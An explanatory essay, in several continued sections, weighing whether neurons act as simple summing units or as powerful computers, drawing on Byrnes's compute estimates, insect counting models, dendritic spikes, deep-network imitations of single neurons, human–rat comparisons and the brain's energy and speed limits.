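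For the brain, Byrnes allows one FLOP for each synaptic event and considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. That is a tenth of the figure Carlsmith thought probably sufficient, and a gaming graphics card on sale in 2023 was nearly that fast. Part of Byrnes's confidence comes from expecting that engineers will reduce the computation needed by perhaps another factor of a hundred when they implement the brain's methods directly instead of simulating neurons, though Byrnes admits to having no justification for that number. The two kinds of console emulator differ by a similar factor, but there is no particular reason why brains should resemble consoles in this respect.

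Engineers design transistors to behave as switches and try to suppress everything else they do, whereas neurons evolved, and evolution will use any effect that helps. Byrnes gives an example in another essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to design a circuit of only 37 logic gates that performed a task that seemed impossible with those parts. Some of its transistors did not work as on-off switches, and the circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. A model that treated every transistor as a switch would not have explained how it worked. Byrnes expects neurons to have dozens of such side effects that evolution has sometimes used.

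Byrnes answers that the useful part of what a circuit does must still be fairly simple. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit helps, there should be an understandable reason. A programmer who knows that reason can write code with the same effect. Byrnes gives the example of a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. After decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain how the group operates, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

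Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit for much of her career, told Carlsmith that its mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models cannot reproduce. One line of code can replace the circuit only if its whole job is to keep time. Neuroscientists don't know the whole job of most parts of the brain, so they can't yet tell how simple those jobs are.

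A cell that helps locusts avoid collisions gives Byrnes better support. Researchers think the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a computer could do directly. But this example also weakens the simple-unit view, because a neuron that takes logarithms does more than add up its inputs.

Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex and much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes locates the instincts. Evolution would keep an inborn reaction that helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499 others, even though no neat rule would explain it. This limits the argument only partly, because the question is whether conversation, planning and invention need complex neurons. Copying every human instinct is a different and probably harder project.

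### How much a brain has learned

Byrnes also argues that a brain's knowledge takes up far less space than one might expect from its number of synapses. The estimate starts from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, whose 175 billion weights would fill 700 gigabytes at full precision. Byrnes guesses that they could be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much of its kind of knowledge, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects, as any person does. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about one gigabyte. If it occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes.

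As a check, Byrnes points out that somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems like a lot. Spread over 100 trillion synapses, that is only about a thousandth of a bit each. But a study that Carlsmith cites put the capacity of a single synapse at 4.7 bits or more, and at that rate 100 trillion synapses could hold nearly 60,000 gigabytes.

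In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader pointed to people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Their text would compress to perhaps 3 gigabytes, but Peek also knew things that are harder to compress, such as phone books. The higher estimate is still only about a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

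Synapses do more than store information, which may explain the gap. If 1,000 different calculations need the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to make it available to all of them. For example, an image-recognition program can learn once how to detect an edge and apply the same weights everywhere in the picture, but each small patch of visual cortex probably has to learn this for itself. Byrnes also came to accept that having far more capacity than it finally fills can help a brain learn.

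One reader objected that the estimate is circular because it assumes that a language model of that period already contained all the knowledge that human-level language requires. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, argued that storing the same knowledge in fewer connections means that using it takes more computing. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seemed to do about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the matching part of the cortex. That comparison is very loose, because it equates a pass through GPT-3 with a human thought lasting a third of a second.

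The estimate depends mostly on the guess that GPT-3 knows 100 times as much as a person, which nobody has measured. Still, it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds before a person's knowledge came close to filling the synapses. This is reasonable evidence that the number of connections overstates what a brain knows, but it doesn't show how complicated each neuron needs to be.

### What insects do with a million neurons

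Insects can do a lot with few neurons. *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review, puts the number in a worker honeybee's brain at about 810,000, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives the often quoted figure of 960,000. A human brain has roughly 100,000 times as many. Bees can still learn to look for food after a certain number of landmarks, and can tell "same" from "different" and "above" from "below".

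In *Are bigger brains better?*, Chittka and Niven (2009) used cases like these to argue that counting, attention and a simple form of categorising may need very few neurons. In their view, larger brains mostly contain more copies of the same circuits, which make perception more precise and detailed and add storage. Larger brains may often be "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors," in a comparison quoted in Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*.

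Some insects have far fewer neurons than bees. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that the smallest known insects have brains of about 10,000 cells or fewer, yet they fly, mate and search for hosts. In one species of wasp, only 215 of the brain's neurons have a nucleus, the part of a cell that contains its genes. This fits the argument that neurons can still signal when much of their machinery is missing, at least during a short adult life.

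But an insect brain is made of real neurons. If a million of them can do so much, it may be because clever behaviour needs little computing, or because each neuron does a lot of it. Building the same ability from artificial units can help to tell these two explanations apart.

Vasas and Chittka (2019), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, did this for counting. They modelled an experiment in which bees learned to choose a display with two items over one with four. A bee flies over the items one at a time, only a centimetre or two away, and sees a small patch of the display at any moment, so each item appears as a change in brightness.

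The first of the four units responds to these changes. It sends a strong signal to the second unit, which jumps close to its maximum at every change, and a weak signal to the third, which builds up a little each time. Both units also feed their output back into themselves, which gives them a fading memory. The fourth unit subtracts the third unit's activity from the second's, so its output falls as the number of items rises. The simulated bee leaves if this output drops below about 0.8, and lands if it finishes its scan with the output still above that level.

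With this rule, the model reproduced a real bee's landings and rejections along its recorded flight path. It could distinguish numbers up to a limit of between four and six, and did better when the numbers differed more, as bees do. It also ranked an empty display below one with two items, which real bees in another experiment had failed to do. Nobody had recorded the flight paths in that experiment, so Vasas and Chittka had to assume an ideal path over each item.

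The network is so small partly because the rest of the bee has to steer the flight, remember which items the bee has already visited and reset the memory afterwards. The first unit also takes its input from a whole group of cells in the visual system. Vasas and Chittka expect real counting to involve more than four neurons, perhaps tens of them because of noise. That is still a tiny fraction of a bee's brain, so the model gives good reason to think that this kind of counting doesn't need powerful neurons.

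A later model supports both explanations. According to *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, Rapp and colleagues matched honeybees' success in a number task with a single spiking neuron. The task must be easy if one model neuron can do it, but the earlier model had used four simpler units for the same job.

### Why more neurons seem to help

Large brains would be wasteful if small circuits were enough for everything. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* links brain size to learning, so size seems to matter even among bees. Among vertebrates, the number of neurons in the pallium is a better guide to ability than brain size. The pallium is the part of the forebrain that includes the cerebral cortex in mammals.

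Birds provide the best evidence for this view. Parrots and songbirds have, on average, twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* notes that some crows and parrots have as many pallial neurons as some primates. These birds' brains weigh at most 25 grams, against about 400 for a chimpanzee's, yet *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes their mental abilities as on a par with those of great apes. A recent survey, cited in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, found that birds with more pallial neurons more often come up with new behaviours.

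Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) found in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* that birds and mammals have far more neurons in the forebrain and cerebellum than reptiles do. They traced most of the difference to as few as four major changes in over 300 million years.

The relationship between neuron count and intelligence is loose, however. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, point out that neuron counts in birds and mammals rise with body mass, so a high count need not mean exceptional intelligence. They also cite small-brained fish with some abilities comparable to those of primates. This matters for animals whose behaviour is hard to test. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports about a third as many cortical neurons as in a gorilla or orangutan, and predicts from this count,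 rather than from observed behaviour, that the whale's abilities fall between those of monkeys and great apes.

The correlation shows that the number of neurons matters, but it can't show how much computing each neuron does. Doubling the number of neurons would double a brain's computing whether each one was a simple adder or a small computer.

Alexander asks why extra neurons should help with something like a visual puzzle in an intelligence test, which people must solve in a minute with little use of stored facts. Somebody who has practised on thousands of these puzzles has stored plenty of patterns to compare with a new one but will still lose to a genius, so a larger store of patterns doesn't seem to explain the advantage of a larger brain. Saying that a larger brain has a larger region for matching patterns doesn't explain much either, because it leaves open why a larger region should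 work better.

Alexander's preferred explanation is that a brain has more concepts than neurons, so each neuron must help represent several concepts. A brain with more neurons could keep the concepts further apart, so that they interfere less with one another, and could explore possible solutions more accurately before it loses track of the problem. Alexander's friend adds that a larger network can represent a richer set of functions and has more ways to reach a good answer, so it is likely to find one sooner. A network that is barely large enough may get better at one problem only by getting worse at another.

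These ideas are speculative, but they would apply to networks of artificial units as well as to brains. They explain why a brain might need a very large number of neurons even if each one is simple.

### Whether many simple tasks need a complex system

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people do a very wide range of things, and that it might take a complex system to do them all even if a fairly simple system could do each one. Four units are enough to build a counter, but a brain also has to decide when to count, what to count and what to do with the answer. Hanson also doubts that engineers will find a design for human-level intelligence that is far simpler than the one that evolved.

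Yet Hanson himself bets that scientists can model brain cells more simply than whole brains. In the parts of the brain that researchers have imitated, such as the early stages of sight and hearing, the cells seem to serve fairly simple functions, and Hanson notes that the same is true of most cells in other organs. The objection is therefore about how complex a mind is, and neurons could still be simple units in a complicated arrangement.

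Byrnes's account of the neocortex could serve as a reply, although Byrnes did not write it as one. It describes the neocortex as a largely uniform machine that learns to predict its inputs and choose actions that bring rewards. Such a machine would not need a separate design for each human skill, because it could learn them all by the same process from different experiences. This reply is more plausible now than when Hanson wrote, because artificial systems could then do only a small range of tasks, while single networks of simple units now handle a very wide one. It still depends on how uniform the neocortex is and how much human thought relies on the older, less orderly parts of the brain that guide the neocortex's learning.

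## The view that each neuron is a powerful computer

The argument that each neuron is a powerful computer is based on its dendrites, where inputs can interact before they reach the soma.

### How a dendrite can compute

Even a dendrite that only conducts signals can respond to the order of its inputs. Suppose one synapse is near the soma and another is near the tip of the same branch, and a signal from the tip takes 5 milliseconds longer to reach the soma. If the tip synapse becomes active 5 milliseconds before the near one, the signals arrive together and add up to a large peak. In the opposite order, they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, and the first has partly faded before the second arrives. The soma therefore responds more strongly to a sequence that moves towards it than to one that moves away.

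In a passive branch, though, inputs that arrive close together each add less than they would alone. The current through a synapse depends on the difference between the local voltage and the voltage at which the current would stop, and neighbouring inputs shrink that difference by raising the local voltage. Scattered inputs therefore have a larger combined effect than clustered ones.

NMDA receptors can reverse this. At the cell's resting voltage, magnesium ions block most of the receptors' channels, and a rise in voltage drives the magnesium out. Modellers describe the effect with the formula

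B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γV) × [Mg²⁺] ÷ 3.57)

where B is the unblocked share of the channels' conductance, V is the local voltage in millivolts, [Mg²⁺] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre and γ sets how sharply the block lifts. With a concentration of 1 and γ at 0.08, B is 1.3% at −70 millivolts, 13% at −40 and 42% at −20. A group of inputs on one branch raises the voltage, which unblocks more channels, which lets in more current and raises the voltage further. If enough inputs arrive within a few tens of milliseconds, the branch produces a large local jump in voltage called an NMDA spike. The same inputs scattered over the tree would each raise the voltage only slightly, and the process would not start.

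Experiments on slices of rat cortex found that inputs close together on one thin branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches simply added up. Each branch behaved rather like an artificial unit with its own function f. Dendrites also have sodium and calcium channels that can produce local spikes, and in some large pyramidal neurons a calcium spike high in the dendritic tree can make the soma fire a rapid burst.

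### What two branches can do that one sum cannot

A hypothetical neuron has two branches and four synapses. Inputs A and B arrive on one branch, and C and D on the other. A branch produces a local spike only if both of its inputs are active, and the soma fires if either branch does. The cell therefore fires for A with B or C with D, but not for A with C or B with D.

A single unit that adds up all four inputs cannot do this with any choice of weights. Call the weights a, b, c and d, and the threshold T. To fire for the right pairs, the unit needs

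a + b ≥ T and c + d ≥ T

and to stay silent for the wrong ones it needs

a + c < T and b + d < T

Adding the two conditions for firing gives a + b + c + d ≥ 2T. Adding the two conditions for silence gives a + b + c + d < 2T. These cannot both be true, so no such unit exists. Three artificial units, one for each branch and one for the soma, can produce this behavior.

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested whether a whole cell works like this. In a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, they activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in varying arrangements. They predicted the cell's firing rate with a simple formula that treated each of several dozen thin end branches as a unit with an S-shaped response, summed the results and applied another function at the soma. This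 two-layer formula explained 94% of the variance in the firing rate, while a single-layer formula explained 82%.

The branches therefore accounted for two-thirds of what the single layer failed to predict, although the single layer was already a fair approximation. But a firing rate is an average over many spikes, and predicting each spike was much harder.

### Imitating a neuron with a deep network

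In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained a deep network to predict, for each millisecond, whether a neuron will fire. The brain-wide total of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is based on this network. It was trained to match a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, the fifth of six layers counting inwards from the surface. The simulated cell had 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment and a zone high in its dendritic tree that could produce calcium spikes.

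Synapses all over the cell received random spikes, at rates up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses each firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each firing four times a second. The rates varied randomly to cover a wide range of conditions, and the cell fired about once a second on average. The artificial network received the same input spikes and learned to predict the cell's spikes and its voltage at the soma.

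The researchers scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher spike score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits this task better than the percentage of correct predictions because the cell is silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a program that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time.

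They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. One artificial unit, given the previous 80 milliseconds of input, imitated it with an AUC of 0.997. For the layer 5 neuron, they searched at length through networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, but found no good match. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at successive moments in time, matched the neuron well with seven layers of 128 units. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

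| Simulated cell | Artificial network that matched it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden layer of 1 unit | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 neuron with NMDA receptors | Seven hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Layer 5 neuron without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |

The most informative result is in the last row of the table. Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation and increased the remaining input to keep the cell firing at the same rate. The cell kept its branching shape and its other ion channels, yet a network with one hidden layer now matched it just as well. This network gave almost no weight to synapses on the tuft, the branches farthest from the soma. Without NMDA receptors, those inputs were almost no help in predicting when the cell would fire.

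Modelling a single branch with NMDA receptors does not require a deep network either. The researchers simulated a branch with nine synapses containing these receptors, and a network with one layer of four units predicted the branch's effect on the soma. One unit responded best to inputs that moved from the tip towards the soma. Only the whole dendritic tree, where thousands of synapses were active together, required many layers.

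People often reduce the result to the claim that one neuron equals about 1,000 artificial ones. Five to eight layers of 128 units contain 640 to 1,024 units, and ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, gives the number as 600 to 900. In Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, Michael London warned against concluding that a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial unit, because how a network's layers relate to its complexity is not obvious. A single, very wide layer might also work, though it would probably take much more data and time to train.

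The published network size is an upper limit on the size needed for this accuracy, because there may be a smaller network that training failed to find.

In an ordinary deep network, training can adjust the weights in every layer. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that in their picture of a neuron, experience changes only the first layer, which corresponds to the synapses. The later layers represent the fixed physics of the cell, so their weights stay the same whatever the animal learns. A cortex made of such neurons would have far more processing steps than its wiring suggests, but not a thousand times as many learned connections.

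The study compares one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine. Nobody can yet record every input to a living neuron and its output, so the networks imitated a simulated neuron instead. A living neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out, which would make it harder to imitate. It may also receive more orderly input than the random spikes used in the simulation, which could make its behaviour easier to predict.

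### Recordings from human dendrites

Studies of rat neurons might understate how much a human neuron can compute, because human neurons have longer dendrites. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a review, gives the average total dendrite length of a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 as 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. Researchers can attach electrodes to individual branches of human dendrites because surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy-looking cortex to treat epilepsy or reach a tumour, and the tissue survives long enough to be studied.

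*Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from such tissue. A steady voltage in the dendrite fell to 37% of its value over every 195 micrometres. The longest dendrites reach the surface, which was on average 850 micrometres above the somas, so only about 1% of a signal from the top would reach the soma. The researchers looked for a mechanism that compensated for this loss and found a kind of calcium spike that nobody had described in cortical neurons.

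Unlike the all-or-nothing spikes at the soma, these calcium spikes were tallest when the input just reached the threshold and became smaller as the input grew. The curve fitted to the recordings falls to 37% of full height when the input is 39% above the threshold, and to about 8% when the input is twice the threshold.

A dendrite with this property could calculate "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. A single summing unit can't do that, because if each input alone reaches a positive threshold, the two together must exceed it. But if either of two groups of synapses is just strong enough to trigger one of the new calcium spikes, activating both gives about twice the threshold input, and the spike nearly disappears. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated neuron with 25 excitatory synapses in each group. Adding inhibitory input brought the spike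 back by reducing the total input to a level that triggers it.

The researchers measured the shrinking spikes in real cells, but found the exclusive-or behaviour in a simulated neuron with the measured curve built in. They did not show a living neuron using two sets of synapses to make this distinction. In the commentary *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) accordingly describe the operation as something that such dendrites can perform in principle.

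It is also unclear how often the result would leave the cell. In 20 of 37 neurons, the dendrite's calcium spikes did not make the soma fire, and the curve came from 12 dendrites of this kind. In 12 other cells, the calcium spikes came in series and did make the soma fire. Four of these cells fired less as the current into the dendrite grew stronger, so in at least these four, the dendrite's unusual response affected what other neurons would receive.

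*Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of layer 5 neurons, found almost the opposite of a compensating mechanism. The researchers placed electrodes on human dendrites as far as 1.8 millimetres from the soma and made the same measurements in rats. A steady signal travelling towards the soma lost half its strength over about 455 micrometres in both species. Human dendrites are much longer, so a signal from a far branch loses more on the way. Recording sites near the main fork of the dendrite were 536 micrometres from the soma in one rat cell and 1,256 micrometres in a human one. If the signal halved every 455 micrometres, about 44% would reach the soma in the rat cell and 15% in the human one.

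Local spikes did not make up the difference. In the human cells they were briefer and often died out before reaching the soma, and the soma seldom fired the rapid bursts common in rats. When the researchers held the voltage of a rat neuron's soma steady, so that it could not fire and send a spike back into the dendrites, the rat's dendritic spikes looked like human ones. When they held the dendrite's voltage steady instead, the soma could fire single spikes but no bursts. The two species therefore seem to differ mainly in how closely the soma and dendrites are coupled, and less in the kinds of channel they have.

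Mark Harnett, one of the senior researchers, suggested in the McGovern Institute's *Electrical properties of dendrites help explain our brain’s unique computing power* that greater separation lets parts of the cell work more independently, which might increase what one neuron can compute. But a branch that works independently also has less influence on whether the cell fires, and separate parts make a neuron a more powerful computer only if their results still reach the axon. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues concluded from the same measurements that processing in the far dendrites has limited influence on the soma's output.

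The two recording studies also differ on excitability. Human dendrites seemed less excitable than rodent dendrites in layer 5 but more excitable in layers 2 and 3. This may be a real difference between layers, but Fişek and Häusser note that it is hard to control for the patients' ages, illnesses and medicines, and for the part of the brain each sample came from. They want side-by-side comparisons using identical methods. Matthew Larkum, who led the study of the new calcium spikes, told ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that it was still unknown whether this activity was unusually complex in humans or unusually simple in rodents.

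### Human and rat neurons compared

In July 2026 the group behind the deep-network study published a direct comparison of human and rat neurons. In the preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues simulated 12 pyramidal neurons from each species. Each set had three cells from layers 2 and 3 combined, and three each from layers 4, 5 and 6. The shapes came from real cells, but the electrical behaviour was again simulated.

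The earlier study measured how large a network must be to imitate a neuron. In this one, the researchers used the same network design for every cell, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it could imitate each one. For every neuron, they ran 12,000 ten-second simulations, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for the final test. They adjusted the input so that all the cells fired about once a second, since a difference in firing rate could have affected the scores. They trained the network three times on each cell from different starting weights.

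They then converted the network's AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2. An AUC of 0.999, a nearly perfect imitation, gives an index of 0, and a poor AUC of 0.9 gives 1. One human neuron had an AUC of 0.99277, which is 0.00723 short of 1. Multiplying this by 1,000 gives 7.23, the logarithm of that is 0.859, and dividing by 2 gives an index of 0.43. A rat neuron with an AUC of 0.99763 has an index of 0.19.

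The human neurons averaged 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the published paper, lists all 24 values. The rat cells range from 0.188 to 0.251 and the human cells from 0.315 to 0.429, so the two species do not overlap. The averages by layer are as follows.

| Cortical layer | Rat average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
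| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |

The index makes a small difference in AUC look larger. Its two averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, so the network imitated both kinds well, although its shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for a typical human neuron. The index also depends on the chosen network, so a value of 0.4 means little on its own. The order of the cells is more dependable, because networks with two or seven layers ranked a subset of the neurons much as the three-layer network had.

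To find the cause of the difference, Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses. The human cells still scored higher on average, but the gap narrowed considerably, so both shape and synapses contribute. Among 58 measurements of shape, the dendrites' total surface area was the best single predictor, explaining 74% of the variation in the index. Adding the length of the longest branch between two forks raised this to 81%, and the best set of four measurements reached 88%. The number of such branches explained only 29%, which suggests that size matters more than branching alone.

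The result for surface area is plausible, since a large tree has room for groups of synapses to interact without disturbing one another. The results for larger sets of measurements are less trustworthy, because the researchers chose the best combinations from 58 candidates but had only 24 cells, so some combinations would fit well by chance. They report that 23 measurements explain the index completely, but 23 measurements and a constant can usually fit any 24 numbers exactly.

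Human NMDA receptors had a larger γ than rat ones, so their block lifted more sharply with voltage, and human synapses let through more current. Changing either property alone raised the index slightly, and changing both raised it much more. On one simulated human branch, about 35 human synapses active at once were enough to set off a steep rise in the response, whereas 50 rat synapses were not. Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the sharper voltage response, but in their tests it also seemed to depend on the stronger current.

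The comparison is therefore sensitive to the synapse settings. The human values came from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2018 study by Guy Eyal and colleagues that fitted detailed models to human cells, and the rat values came from a separate modelling project. The preprint cites a later study with conflicting evidence on whether human NMDA receptors differ in this way. If human receptors are like those of rats, much of the species difference in the index will disappear.

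The simulated dendrites also had no sodium or calcium channels, so the index reflects neither the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues discovered nor the weak dendritic spikes that Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded. Including the calcium spikes might increase the human advantage, while including the weak spikes might reduce it. Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, attributes such omissions to a shortage of measurements from human dendrites.

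### What the researchers conclude about intelligence

The researchers think that the power of individual neurons may help explain why humans are so intelligent. In *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, a press release about the study, Steigman (2026) quotes Idan Segev as saying that "a single human neuron is itself an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". Steigman presents the finding as a challenge to the idea that intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and connections, and suggests that more capable neurons may have been important in the evolution of human thought.

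The preprint argues more specifically that humans may have gained both more neurons in layers 2 and 3 and more computing in each one. These layers take up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in rodents, and in this study they contained the human neurons with the highest index. The evidence is thin because the study included only three cells per species from these layers, but other groups can check the pattern by simulating more neurons.

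A comparison with rats cannot show that any of this is unique to humans. The press release refers to "other mammals", but the study included no monkeys, apes, elephants or whales. Large dendrites might be common in large brains, and the index would then rise with brain size regardless of intelligence. Aizenbud and colleagues propose studying other primates next, and want to find out how the complexity of single cells affects whole networks. For now, the evidence for a link to intelligence is that humans have both a higher index and greater abilities than rats, but the two species differ in many other ways.

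After the 2021 study, Segev called for AI engineers to replace each simple unit in a deep network with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. Simple units can approximate the same functions, so any advantage would have to come from faster learning or less computing.

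## The view that neurons are complex because they are living, evolved hardware

A neuron has to build, feed and repair itself, whereas a computer chip leaves the factory finished, gets its power from outside and is replaced when it fails. If much of a neuron's complexity comes from these demands, a machine that doesn't face them could think with simpler parts.

Being made of cells has advantages and drawbacks. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, credits cell biology with letting neurons connect, adapt and carry out a huge variety of operations. But neurons can use only a little energy for their size, which limits how much information they can send and how clearly they can send it.

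### Energy

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, or closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one.

Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated that one spike in an average human pyramidal neuron uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. The currents that the spike sets off in other neurons account for 52% of this use, and sending the spike along the axon accounts for 33%. Most of the rest goes to spreading the spike back into the cell's own dendrites and to releasing and recycling neurotransmitter.

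The cortex as a whole uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP a minute. Roughly half of that pays for work unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials along axons and dendrites, and another 38% keeps neurons and glia at their resting voltage. That leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for pumping ions back after spikes, which takes 2.2 billion molecules per spike. With 19 billion neurons in the cortex, Lennie's figure for the average firing rate follows:

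3.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 60 seconds ÷ (1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons) ÷ (2.2 × 10⁹ per spike) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

If cortical neurons fired an average of 1.8 spikes a second each, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 spikes a second, they would use more than the whole body does. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes a second, only about one cortical neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, even if all the others stay silent.

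Newer measurements suggest that spikes use less energy than this. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that the sodium entering a neuron during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. But even if the electrical pulse used no energy, the currents in the receiving cells would keep Lennie's average below 0.3 spikes a second. Quanta Magazine's average of 4 spikes a second is much higher, probably because recordings miss quiet cells. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* puts that bias at around a factor of ten.

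Neurons may fire slowly because it saves energy. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that evolution favoured sending the most information per molecule of ATP, and that the best rate by that measure is under 10 spikes a second. Without regard to energy, a neuron could send the most information at about 250 spikes a second. The same pressure to save energy may explain why a spike that arrives at a synapse releases transmitter only about 20% of the time.

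Energy may also explain why dendrites do some processing of their own. In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that long-distance communication in the human cortex uses 3.5 watts and computation only 0.1 watts, a ratio of 35 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on which energy uses count as computation. Lennie attributed more than half the energy used by a spike to the receiving cells, where inputs combine. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a 2026 review, similarly puts the soma and dendrites at 50 to 60% of a neuron's energy use, and the axon at 18 to 40%. By all these estimates, sending signals still takes a lot of energy, so a cell that combines many inputs before sending anything could save a lot.

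*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in artificial networks. It replaces the units of an image-recognition network with branched ones. Each branch sums its own inputs and applies a simple function to the total, and the unit sends out only the sum of its branches' outputs.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept the number of weights the same. A layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs each has 64 weights. A layer of four units, each with four branches that receive four inputs, also has 64 weights but sends out four signals instead of eight. On a standard collection of photographs, the branched networks did about as well as the ordinary ones, as long as they had at least a quarter as many units. The same was true after the researchers removed 85% of the weights.

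So the branches let a network do the same work with fewer signals, but they did not noticeably increase what a network of a given size could learn. One of the researchers was Panayiota Poirazi, whose 2003 study had compared a pyramidal neuron to a two-layer network. Both findings can be true, since a neuron might be equivalent to several artificial units and still have evolved its branches mainly to save on wiring. However, the branched units did not produce spikes, so the experiment can only suggest why real dendrites evolved.

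### Speed

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell notes that both figures are about a million times lower than those for computer chips. Many axons are far slower. In a thin axon without myelin, the fatty wrapping that speeds up conduction, a signal may travel at one metre a second or less, taking at least a tenth of a second to cover 10 centimetres.

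If each step of processing, from one neuron to the next, takes 10 milliseconds, a driver who brakes half a second after seeing a child in the road has used at most 50 steps in a row. A one-gigahertz processor goes through 500 million cycles in the same time. The mathematician John von Neumann concluded in 1958 that slow, inaccurate neurons must do many things at once and few things in sequence, as *Brain architecture* (2008) recounts. This may be one reason the connections between areas of a macaque's brain are longer in total than they need to be. Long connections use more resources, but they reduce the number of steps between distant areas.

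Because the brain has time for so few steps, it benefits from doing more in each one. A dendrite that combines its inputs locally can complete an extra stage of processing without sending a signal down another axon and across another synapse. A chip has much less need for this because it can run the two stages in sequence and still finish long before a brain would.

Byrnes suggests in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the entire cerebellum is a huge workaround for slow signals. On this account, the cerebellum learns to predict the signals that other parts of the brain will send, and sends them early. For example, if a correction to a reaching arm would normally arrive a tenth of a second late, the cerebellum can learn which circumstances come before the correction and trigger it sooner.

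The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, so if Byrnes is right, most of the brain's neurons do a job that a faster machine would need much less. Many neuroscientists agree that the cerebellum predicts the results of movements, but the claim that it exists mainly to make up for delays is more speculative. A robot with very fast chips would still need some prediction, because its limbs take time to move. Byrnes's idea also explains the number of neurons better than their complexity, since most cells in the cerebellum are granule cells with only a few synapses.

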